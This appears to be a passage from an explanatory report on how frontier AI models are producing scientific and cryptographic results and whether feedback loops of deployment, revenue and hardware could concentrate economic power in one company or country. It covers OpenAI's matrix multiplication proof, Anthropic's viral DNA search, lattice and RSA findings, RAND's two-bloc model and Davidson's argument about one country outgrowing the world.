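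OpenAI also found the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work of multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers grows with n. The school method needs about n³ operations, and decades of research had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. An OpenAI paper in October lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November the company published a proof that no method can do better. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that an unnamed internal model produced the proof.

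The proof works by contradiction, showing that a faster method would allow lists to be checked for repeated entries with less computation than that task is known to require. The Lean version covers calculations without division, while the written proof also allows division, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), an article on the Russian site ixbt.com. Matrix multiplication takes up much of the work of training and running AI models, but the proof does not make any computer faster. It concerns how the number of operations grows for very large matrices.

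### A search through viral DNA

In biology, the agents could do only the early part of the work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced the company's new biology laboratory and its first major result. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

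About 950 agents using Claude Mythos 5 worked for 21 hours. They searched 1.94 billion clusters of similar proteins, picked out some 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. SMARTmania's Czech article *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* describes how one agent sent another to look at the DNA next to an odd group of enzymes. The second agent read the DNA as plain text and noticed a short repeating pattern, although nobody had asked the agents to look for repeats. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and compared the pattern with known systems before reporting to the biologists.

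Human-led experiments then showed that cells turn the repeated stretch into short RNA molecules, as they do with CRISPR. The gaps between the repeats are four to seven times as long as in CRISPR, and the usual CRISPR genes are missing. Nobody has yet shown that the enzyme is active, or what the system does.

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively for that research. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them.

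If Mestre is right about the overlap, a small university group reached the same point without 950 agents, and Anthropic's lead over it was short or nonexistent. The dispute also raises a different concern about concentration, because scientists worldwide now discuss unfinished work with a few companies' models, and those companies have started to compete with the scientists. A company that exploited these conversations would know about discoveries in many fields before publication.

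### Published results from private models

The companies published these results, often within weeks.

| Finding | The company had it by | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | June | 28 July |
| Yang–Mills proof | 9 September | 26 October |
| Attack on lattice problems | 16 November | 30 November |

The Yang–Mills proof took longest to become fully public. In a statement quoted by the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), OpenAI says it waited for the Lean version, which was finished on 16 October. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the physicists on the committee then withheld the 1,147-page text for about another month and released it only after other researchers objected. The secrecy achieved little, because outside groups used AI agents to derive similar explanations within hours of the Lean code's release.

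The Riemann, Yang–Mills, matrix multiplication and lattice results all came from internal or unreleased models, so outsiders could use the results more freely than the models. A published theorem helps everybody, but a company with a better private model can find the next one first.

So far, no company has kept such a lead for long. On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, an important step towards the full Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic had a proof of the full hypothesis six weeks later. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger solution in November. Older models can sometimes catch up too. In May,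 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about points in a plane. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports that a November study in the journal PNAS showed that another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had reproduced the result in eight attempts.

These cases suggest that a few companies share an advantage that lasts weeks or months. Both leading companies are American, so the United States' advantage over other countries may last longer than either company's advantage over the other.

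### What a codebreaker could gain by silence

Mathematicians gain very little from keeping a theorem secret, but an attack on a code is most valuable while nobody else knows about it, because the code's users will switch to a better one as soon as they find out. The British agency that discovered public-key encryption early got little from keeping it secret, but it had found a way to protect messages, not a way to read other people's.

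The lattice attack that Anthropic published on 30 November would have been useless to anyone who found it and kept it secret. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers have used them to build new codes meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model found a faster quantum method for some lattice problems. Anthropic published it with three other papers, which The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) says increased confidence in a slower alternative.

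MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers concluded that, at the sizes used in the two American standards, the new method would take far more computing power than older attacks, which are themselves impractical. Researchers who had read the paper told NPR that the attack needs at least 2^1000 quantum bits (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Such a machine could not exist because it would need more atoms than the observable universe contains.

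Two days later, American officials described more worrying discoveries. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some cryptography in current use, without naming it. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the companies had briefed him. He advised people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, according to Gongora, in *Digital security*. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and "valid". Both governments say there is no immediate and widespread threat.

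A company or government that secretly made a practical discovery of this kind could gain a great deal. Intelligence agencies already store encrypted messages that they hope to read later, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". If the discoverer had such a store, it could immediately read years of old messages, including diplomatic and industrial secrets. It might also be able to forge the signatures that prove a payment or software update is genuine.

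Whoever found the attack could then keep reading new messages until the users changed their encryption. American agencies have until the end of 2030 to switch their most important systems to quantum-resistant key exchange, and until 2035 to convert the rest. A secret attack found in late 2026 might work against some targets for four to nine years. It would fail against many others, since 70% of British internet traffic already uses quantum-resistant key exchange.

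The advantage could end sooner if somebody else found the same attack or a spy stole it. The American agencies expect criminals and foreign adversaries to gain similar AI capabilities, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility that spies could steal any codebreaking methods the AI companies discover.

In these cases the companies chose to disclose what they found, and the American government benefited from early warning because Anthropic gave it advance copies of both the July and the November papers. The public record cannot show what others have found. Generous and colleagues warn that a lack of announcements should not reassure anyone, because any country would try to keep a strategic breakthrough secret.

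### National programmes

Companies, not governments, announced all the major results above. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues wrote that American national security institutions could make little use of the most powerful AI models for many important needs. They blamed a lack of computing infrastructure and slow procurement, and contrasted this with the close ties between China's AI companies and its army. They wanted the national laboratories to run very large searches of their own. They argued that no theory predicts what 100,000 agents on a supercomputer could discover, so a country has to run such a search to find out.

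Later that month, President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission. The order directed the Department of Energy, which oversees 17 national laboratories, to connect their supercomputers and scientific data with AI models and robotic laboratories. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. The government would supply data, instruments and some of the computing power but rely on companies for the best models.

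China's State Council put science first among the fields in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. The European Union began a pilot called RAISE that November to pool computing power, data and researchers for AI in science. The pilot's budget of €107 million is about a five-thousandth of what the largest American technology companies were expected to spend on computing clusters in 2026. But public programmes have some things the companies lack, such as particle accelerators, nuclear test data and decades of unpublished measurements. These will matter more if experiments become the main limit on discovery.

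### Where the process slows

Generous and colleagues give three examples of AI moving ahead of earlier trends. At the earlier pace, protein structure predictions would not have matched the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations, a gain that would have taken until 2045 through faster hardware alone. AI also identified nearly 400,000 new stable materials, equivalent to 160 years of work at the previous rate of about 2,500 a year.

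All three are gains in prediction. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and someone still has to make a predicted material before anyone can build with it. A laboratory that made and tested ten materials every day would take about 110 years to get through 400,000. AI can help by ranking the candidates, but the value of the search then depends on how good the ranking is.

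Anthropic's DNA search shows that a faster first step may do little to shorten the whole research process. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic, Claude scopre un nuovo enzima*, scientists first noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987 but did not understand the system well enough to use it until 2012. If the agents saved two months of a ten-year process, they shortened it by less than 2%. To speed up the whole process, AI would also have to reduce the number of failed experiments or run laboratory equipment around the clock. Trials in patients would still take time, because checking whether a drug is safe after five years requires following patients for that long.

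In some fields, nobody can do the decisive experiment. HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* quotes South African physicists on quantum gravity, the attempt to reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity. Kevin Goldstein of Wits University expects AI to surpass the best mathematicians and theoretical physicists within five years. He still considers a unified theory very unlikely in the near future, because experimenters cannot easily reach the energies involved. His colleague Vishnu Jejjala adds that the Yang–Mills model had a fixed target, a known strategy and a way to check each line, whereas physicists do not agree on what they need to prove in quantum gravity.

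Checking can also be slow when it requires no experiment. During several months of cryptography work, Anthropic's researchers spent most of their time verifying Claude's results, and the company expects human reviewers to become a bottleneck. Lean can check a proof only after someone has translated both the problem and the proof into its formal language. OpenAI had to withdraw three mathematics papers in October because of a sign error, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

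These limits shift the advantage towards whoever has laboratories, patients, instruments and expert reviewers. Universities and countries without frontier models have many of these, which gives them bargaining power. But a rich AI company can build or buy much of what it needs, as Anthropic did when it set up its own biology laboratory in 2026.

### Gaps between scientists

AI could widen the gaps between scientists as well as between countries. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and became research project leaders 1.4 years earlier. The range of topics studied shrank by almost 5% with the use of AI, apparently because AI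 works best in fields that already have plenty of data. Ambitious scientists at rich institutions may be more likely to adopt new tools, which could explain some of the career gap. Much of the data also predates today's agents.

Language models seem to help some disadvantaged scientists the most. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found that researchers posted at least a third more papers after they appeared to start using such models, though more papers may not mean more discoveries. The increase was largest, 43 to 89% depending on the website, among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. Many of them write in English as a second language, so the models probably made writing papers easier for them.

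AI could also reduce the advantage of working near the right people. Sourati and Evans, cited by Generous and colleagues, studied important innovations in materials and found that discovery slowed by more than half on average when the scientists who knew the necessary concepts were several acquaintances apart. A model with knowledge of every field could supply the missing concept to a scientist at a remote university as easily as to one at Stanford.

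The HAWK attack suggests that AI could both spread and concentrate the ability to do research. A researcher with no special training in lattice cryptography led the project, which found what the experts had missed, so expertise mattered less than it used to. But the project needed a restricted model and about $100,000 of computing, as much as one of the mathematicians in the factoring example would earn in five months. A specialist at a university without that access could have had a better idea of where to look and still not found the attack first.

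## Deployment, income and hardware that reinforce each other

In the data loop, a company can learn from customers' use of its AI models where the models fail and train better ones, which attract more customers. In the reinvestment loop, it can spend the money customers pay on chips, serve more customers and earn more. Neither loop needs AI that improves itself, so even if people did all the research, the company with the most customers might keep extending its lead, and a country with many such companies might do the same.

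In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models both loops for RAND. In the model, a bloc has a decisive economic advantage if feedback is widening its lead, whatever the size of that lead. A leader that is 5% richer has the advantage if its lead is growing, while one that is ten times richer does not if its lead is shrinking. Sytsma leaves open whether such an advantage would bring political or military power.

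### The two-bloc model

A leader and a follower each produce a single good with capital, human workers and AI. The model describes each difference between them as a gap, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. A gap of 0 means that they are equal, 0.69 that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 that it has a hundred times as much. There are five gaps:

- **x**, technology: how much a unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI supplies it.
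- **z**, deployment: how much labour each bloc has per human worker once its AI is included. If a bloc runs *a* AI workers for every person, and each does the work of η people, it has 1 + ηa units of labour per person.
- **h**, hardware: the capacity to run AI.
- **k**, capital: all other machines, buildings and equipment.
- **y**, income per person.

The income gap follows from the others:

y = αk + (1 − α)(x + z)

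Here α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. If investors respond at once to higher productivity, k equals x + z, and so does y. A leader with twice the technology and twice the labour per person is then four times as rich. In a slower version, the capital gap moves towards the income gap at the rate at which capital wears out, δ, which is 7 to 12% a year:

change in k = δ(y − k)

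The remaining three gaps change each year as follows:

change in x = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head starts in technology, deployment and hardware, which last 3 to 24 months and then fade. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. Imitation, hiring and theft push λx, the rate for technology, below zero. At −0.14 per year, a technology gap halves in about five years. AI that speeds up AI research could push λx above zero, so that the gap would grow on its own.

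The other symbols connect the gaps to one another. β is how much a bloc learns from using AI, ρ is how much use increases as technology improves, and μ is how strongly higher income speeds up hardware growth. τ slows the leader's deployment when its lead in deployment exceeds its lead in hardware, and min(z, h) means that a bloc learns only from AI it has the chips to run. The data loop runs through β and ρ. The reinvestment loop runs from income through μ to hardware, then through β to technology and back to income.

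### When a gap grows

The simplest case is one in which the head start is over, chips are plentiful and capital adjusts at once. Only technology and deployment then matter:

change in x = λx·x + β·z

change in z = ρ·x + λz·z

If both decay rates are −0.2, both cross-effects (β and ρ) are 0.3, and the two gaps start equal, each gap loses 20% of its size a year to decay and gains 30% from the other. Each therefore grows by 10% a year and doubles in about seven years (ln 2 / 0.1 = 6.9). With cross-effects of 0.1, each gap shrinks by 10% a year and halves in about seven years.

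Because a gap is a logarithm, doubling it squares the ratio. The table follows a leader that starts with twice the follower's income.

| Time | Leader's income relative to follower's, cross-effects of 0.3 | The same, cross-effects of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 times | 2 times |
| 6.9 years | 4 times | 1.4 times |
| 13.9 years | 16 times | 1.2 times |
| 20.8 years | 256 times | 1.1 times |

In general, the gaps shrink only if λx + λz is negative and λxλz is larger than βρ. In the example, λxλz is 0.04, while βρ is 0.09 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. So a lead can grow even though a fifth of it leaks away every year, if use and technology reinforce each other strongly enough. If λx is positive and λz is negative, the second condition always fails and the gaps always grow.

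When chips are scarce, deployment can grow only as fast as hardware, and the reinvestment loop takes over. If the technology gap fades by itself and capital adjusts at once, the lead grows when

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

With λx and λh both at −0.2, β has to be above 0.6 if μ is 0.05, but only above 0.2 if μ is 0.1. A chip shortage therefore slows the leader but can also protect its lead, because the poorer follower finds it even harder to buy chips. Slow-moving capital delays the growth of the income gap but doesn't prevent it.

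### What the simulations found

Nobody has measured most of these quantities for advanced AI, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges, with every value in a range equally likely.

| Symbol | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λx | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research loses its value; forecasts of AI-driven research |
| λz | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λh | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
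| μ | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI infrastructure spending of 0.3 to 10% of output |
| η | 1 to 16 | AI that works around the clock and up to four times as efficiently |
| β, ρ | 0 to 1 | None |
| τ | 0.1 to 0.9 | None |
| φ, ξ, ψ | 0 to 1 | None |

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, 500 for each combination of four head starts and two speeds of capital adjustment. He counted how often the leader became a hundred times as rich per person as the follower, which would require its economy to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. For comparison, Britain manufactured 38 times as much per person as China in 1913.

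| Head start | Runs that converge | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common but barely changed how many runs converged, because the conditions for growth do not include the head start. In the remaining 28% of runs, the gap was on course to grow but stayed below a hundredfold. Leaders in these runs were on average only about 30% richer than followers after 20 years, so a bloc could have a decisive economic advantage for two decades without becoming much richer than its rivals.

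In total, 2,024 runs reached a hundredfold gap. In 1,942 of them (96%), λx was positive, so technology reinforced itself. The reinvestment loop was responsible for 80 of the others and the data loop for two. The data loop rarely produced such a gap alone because a shortage of chips soon limited growth in use. A newsletter summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

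#### If the follower responds late

Sytsma also tested two responses by a follower that waits until the leader is five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its access to chips and infrastructure. In "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

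| Response | Technology reinforces itself | Technology gap fades by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak to strong | below 1% | 10–19% |

The low success rates in the middle column depend heavily on the size of the response Sytsma assumed. Weak, medium and strong denial lower λx by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. If λx is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, these cuts bring it below zero in 4%, 8% and 12% of cases, close to the success rates in the table. A follower able to halve the leader's λx would succeed much more often.

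Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response matters more than its strength. That fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it began early enough. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial worked about equally well there at a range of early starting points, and even at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial. These figures come from only about 80 runs, however.

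Few of those trailing in AI could cut the leader off from every layer of the AI supply chain. China could withhold gallium and rare earths, but it could not stop TSMC from making chips for American companies.

### How much of the result was assumed

The range for λx largely determines how many runs diverge. Five-eighths of it lies above zero, so about 62.5% of the runs had to diverge whatever the other values were. Splitting the runs by the sign of λx gives a clearer picture. (The numbers of runs in each row are those expected from the range.)

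| Technology gap | Runs | Converge | Reach a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by itself | about 2,500 | none | about 78% |
| Fades by itself | about 1,500 | about 56% | about 5% |

The share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 39 to 62%, therefore mostly reflects how much of the range Sytsma gave to self-reinforcing technology. It is not the probability that the leader in AI will become a hundred times as rich. In a separate illustration of an intelligence explosion, Sytsma set λx to just 0.1. If the range had ended there, only a quarter of the runs would have diverged by assumption. The second row of the table is more informative about the two loops, and suggests that they could often widen a lead but would rarely make it enormous within 20 years.

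The upper limit of 0.5 comes from Eth and Davidson's work on the software intelligence explosion. Software progress currently adds about 1.4 a year to the logarithm of performance, and Sytsma supposes that AI researchers would make it four times as fast. Half of software progress counts towards the technology gap, and a quarter of the leader's extra speed lasts despite imitation:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

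This result is the amount that AI researchers would add to the leader's technology gap in a year, but in the model, λx multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1, where the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The model therefore understates the leader's extra speed when the gap is smaller and overstates it when the gap is larger.

Keeping λx constant for 20 years also leads to impossible results. If λx is 0.5, a technology gap grows about 22,000-fold in that time. Because the gap is a logarithm, a leader whose technology was 1% better than the follower's at the start would have technology about 10^95 times better at the end. Sytsma acknowledges that the linear equations are an approximation and that catching up may get easier as the gap widens. In that case, the gap would stop growing at some large size.

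The range for β also allows for very strong effects. At its midpoint of 0.5, a bloc that uses AI twice as much as its rival, and has the chips to do so, adds 41% a year to its technological advantage before any of it fades. If chips were unlimited and β and ρ were both drawn from 0 to 1, the data loop would overcome imitation in about 86% of the draws in which technology fades by itself. The loop does poorly in the simulations because of the hardware limit, so that result is weak evidence about whether learning from use is powerful in reality.

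The ranges probably make the reinvestment loop too weak. With μ at 0.05 and λh at −0.2, a bloc with 16 times its rival's income would end up with only twice as much hardware, but if both spent the same share of their income on chips, it would have about 16 times as much. In another way the model makes the loop too strong, at least for today's economies, because it assumes that output grows in proportion to the AI a bloc can run.

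### Labour and trade

That last assumption follows from treating AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. If AI can do every job, a bloc never runs short of workers and can expand output as long as it has hardware and capital. An appendix to Sytsma's report relaxes this with the formula

labour per person = (1 + (ηa)^ε)^(1/ε)

An ε of 1 means that AI can replace people perfectly. Sytsma finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible with values between 0 and 1, where more AI can raise output without limit. If ε is negative, production requires both people and AI, and the size of the human workforce limits how much more AI can add. If ε is −1 and a bloc's AI already does as much work as its people, even infinitely many AI workers could at most double the bloc's effective labour. Deployment could then add only a limited amount to the income gap. Jobs that AI cannot do, such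 as some laboratory work or care, might create such a limit.

The model also has no trade in AI services between the blocs. The decay rates stand in for every way technology passes from one to the other. A follower could buy the leader's AI and become richer without developing its own, which would narrow the income gap. But these purchases would also give the leader money and data, and the follower's own AI companies might lose customers. Trade could therefore weaken the loops or extend them across borders, and the model cannot show which effect is larger.

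The model also leaves out third countries. Two followers could pool their resources, and a supplier such as the Netherlands could sell chipmaking machines to both sides or to neither.

### Whether AI income pays for more hardware

Anthropic's accounts are some of the clearest evidence that the reinvestment loop can work. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, and reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) calculated from the prospectus that the company earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, but more than two dollars in the second quarter of 2026, enough to cover that compute and leave money for more.

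Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the next quarter, but quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. It mainly blamed computing power bought under expensive short-term contracts, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before. In RAND's model the leader keeps all the income from its better technology, but in practice competition passes some of it on to customers.

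Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. By Tully's count, 70% of the value of its main infrastructure contracts is non-cancellable, so the company must pay that share even if it doesn't need the chips. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the money. If demand grows too slowly to produce that revenue, the contracts could weaken the lead they were meant to secure.

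Anthropic has received much more money from investors than from its operations. In the first half of 2026 its business generated $3.9 billion in cash, while a single funding round in May raised $65 billion. At the end of June it still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company can therefore acquire hardware years before it has earned the money for it. This can help a leader, but also a follower that persuades investors it will catch up.

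#### A leader that lost its income lead

OpenAI had far more revenue than Anthropic in 2025 but lost that lead within a year. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.1 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's, and its costs were $34 billion. At the end of November 2026, its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before and 20% below its target. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links OpenAI's slowdown to customers' dislike of a new model and to competition from Anthropic and Google.

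The two figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI does not disclose how it calculates its annual rate. But if either loop were as strong among companies as in the model's diverging runs, the company with more users and nearly three times the income should have moved further ahead. Customers can switch models within days, which makes λz strongly negative for companies, though it may be less negative for countries. Most of OpenAI's lost business seems to have gone to other American companies, so this did little to narrow the American lead over China.

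#### The largest buyers of hardware

Much of the new hardware belongs to companies that earn most of their money from older businesses. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent $496.7 billion on data centres and other fixed assets in the first nine months of 2026, 93% more than a year earlier, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), an article on the Turkish site hisse.net. Their operating cash flow rose only 24%, to $498 billion, so they invested nearly all of it, compared with 64% a year earlier.

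PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that spending overtook income in the latest quarter, when those four companies and Oracle spent $31.8 billion more than their operations generated and only Microsoft covered its own spending. The five sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) adds that Bank of America expects the largest data centre companies to invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow would cover.

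These companies can keep increasing their investment quickly only if AI earns much more or lenders stay willing. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that Google's managers admitted that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot bring in less advertising money than ordinary search links. Amazon's cloud business, however, grew by 39% in a year. Supply delays can also limit investment. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*.

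It is unclear whether spending on this scale would be enough to widen a national lead. The large American technology companies spend roughly 2% of American output on computing clusters, which corresponds to a μ of 0.02 on Sytsma's scale. If the decay rates λx and λh are both −0.2, the reinvestment loop would widen the lead only with a β above 1.8, well outside Sytsma's range. If both leads faded half as fast, a β of 0.4 would be enough. Nobody has measured either decay rate for AI closely enough to choose between these cases.

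China has much less income from AI than the United States and is adding much less computing power, which is consistent with the loop. But American export controls also limit China's purchases, so income explains only part of the difference.

### Whether use improves the models

Customer data can clearly improve a narrow product. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Agent-in-the-Loop* at Airbnb, where a language model helps support staff answer customers. As they worked, the staff recorded which of two suggested replies was better, whether they used a suggestion and why, whether the model had found relevant information, and what information was missing. Engineers used this feedback to build the next version. The model's replies became 8.4% more helpful, staff used its suggestions 4.5% more often, and the share of relevant material among its first eight search results rose by 14.8%.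 The time between new versions fell from months to weeks.

The gains came from questions that employees answered as part of their job, which are much more informative than records of ordinary chats. The gains were also limited to customer support at one company, Airbnb, and learning its refund rules does not help a model design chips.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) followed successive versions of a chat model designed to be engaging. Human judges preferred the third version to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 37.4% of comparisons, and the seventh in 46.2%. Small trials with real users suggested that newer versions held people's attention better, though some results were also consistent with no effect. This is weak evidence for the data loop, because all these versions came before the full launch in July 2024 and the developers chose between them mainly with tests that needed no live users. A model can also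 become more engaging without becoming more capable.

Estimating β would require comparing developers with different numbers of users, which neither study does. OpenAI had several hundred million users when Anthropic caught up with it, so the number of users alone cannot matter very much. The kind of use may matter more. A company whose customers give its agents long programming tasks can see whether the finished code works, while a casual conversation seldom has a result that anyone can check. But Anthropic excludes business customers' data from training by default, although the consumer terms it introduced in August 2025 allow it to train on the chats and coding sessions of individual users who do not opt out. Businesses therefore contribute little to the most direct form of the data loop, but Anthropic can still learn from their complaints and from what they are willing to pay for.

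Anthropic does not expect the money and experience it gains from customers to be enough to keep it competitive. According to Mowshowitz, its prospectus presents AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan and warns that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to build such AI.

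## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country that produced almost everything in the world could dominate the others without attacking any of them. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, asks whether AI could bring this about. He calls the essay speculative and considers only the economics, leaving out the chance that other countries would use force to stop the leader. Like Sytsma, whose two blocs never trade with each other, Davidson starts by assuming no trade. He then asks what happens when countries can buy from and copy one another.

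### Why accelerating growth favours the largest economy

Economies that grow at the same constant percentage rate keep their relative sizes. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and if both double every 30 years, it will still be about eight times as large in a century. Davidson expects AGI, together with robots that can do physical work, to end this pattern. Today a country can spend its income on more machines but cannot buy more people to run them. Once machines can do all the work, it can spend its income on more labour, which produces more output and so pays for still more labour. Growth would then be superexponential, meaning the percentage rate keeps rising.

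He illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the number of years and k is a constant. In this equation, an economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so its growth rate doubles when its output doubles. The table uses k = 0.01 and starting outputs of 2 and 1.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate |
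|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 3.3% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 | 10% |
| 45 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 | 20% |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 | 100% |

The leader's output becomes infinite in year 50, so growth would have to slow before then. The follower reaches an output of 2 that year, so it is still 50 years behind. Only the capability lead has grown, as it did for the two research networks whose doubling time got shorter.

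The leader must also grow extraordinarily fast to get far ahead. By the time it produces eleven times as much as the follower, its output is doubling in two and a half years. Davidson thinks technology near its limits could double both AI labour and physical infrastructure within weeks, though he notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

### Trade and the need for half the world's output

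The equation wrongly ties each country's growth to the size of its own economy. Denmark's small size does not make it grow more slowly than the United States, because Danish companies can buy American software and sell to American customers. Davidson argues that if countries trade freely, growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading with each other, they would form the larger bloc and outgrow it.

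A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away from the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that point through its lead in AI. He notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, but it would reach 73% if American output grew eightfold while everyone else's stayed the same. But Britain started from a very small share and never came close to half.

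An alliance would start from a much stronger position, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output. China could also come to produce more than half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up.

A model that allows for trade and movements of capital gives much lower figures for a milder form of AI. Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, assume that capital's share of income grows ten times as fast as it has recently, and that the United States keeps a technological edge over China all century. Investment flows towards the better technology, but in 2100 the United States, still the largest economy, produces only 25.3% of world output, well short of half, and China produces 16.9%. The model does not include machines that can replace all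 workers, so its results have little bearing on Davidson's scenario.

#### No country makes everything

Even a country with 60% of world output would need things that only others make. Without ASML's machines, for example, it would have to repeat decades of Dutch engineering before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade could cut every country's output to a third, but argues that the leader would still have more than half of what remained and, at such growth rates, would soon recover. If output doubles every year, an economy that has fallen to a third of its size regains the loss in 19 months. The leader might even avoid this loss, either by using a credible threat to stop trading to win a favourable deal or by withdrawing from trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

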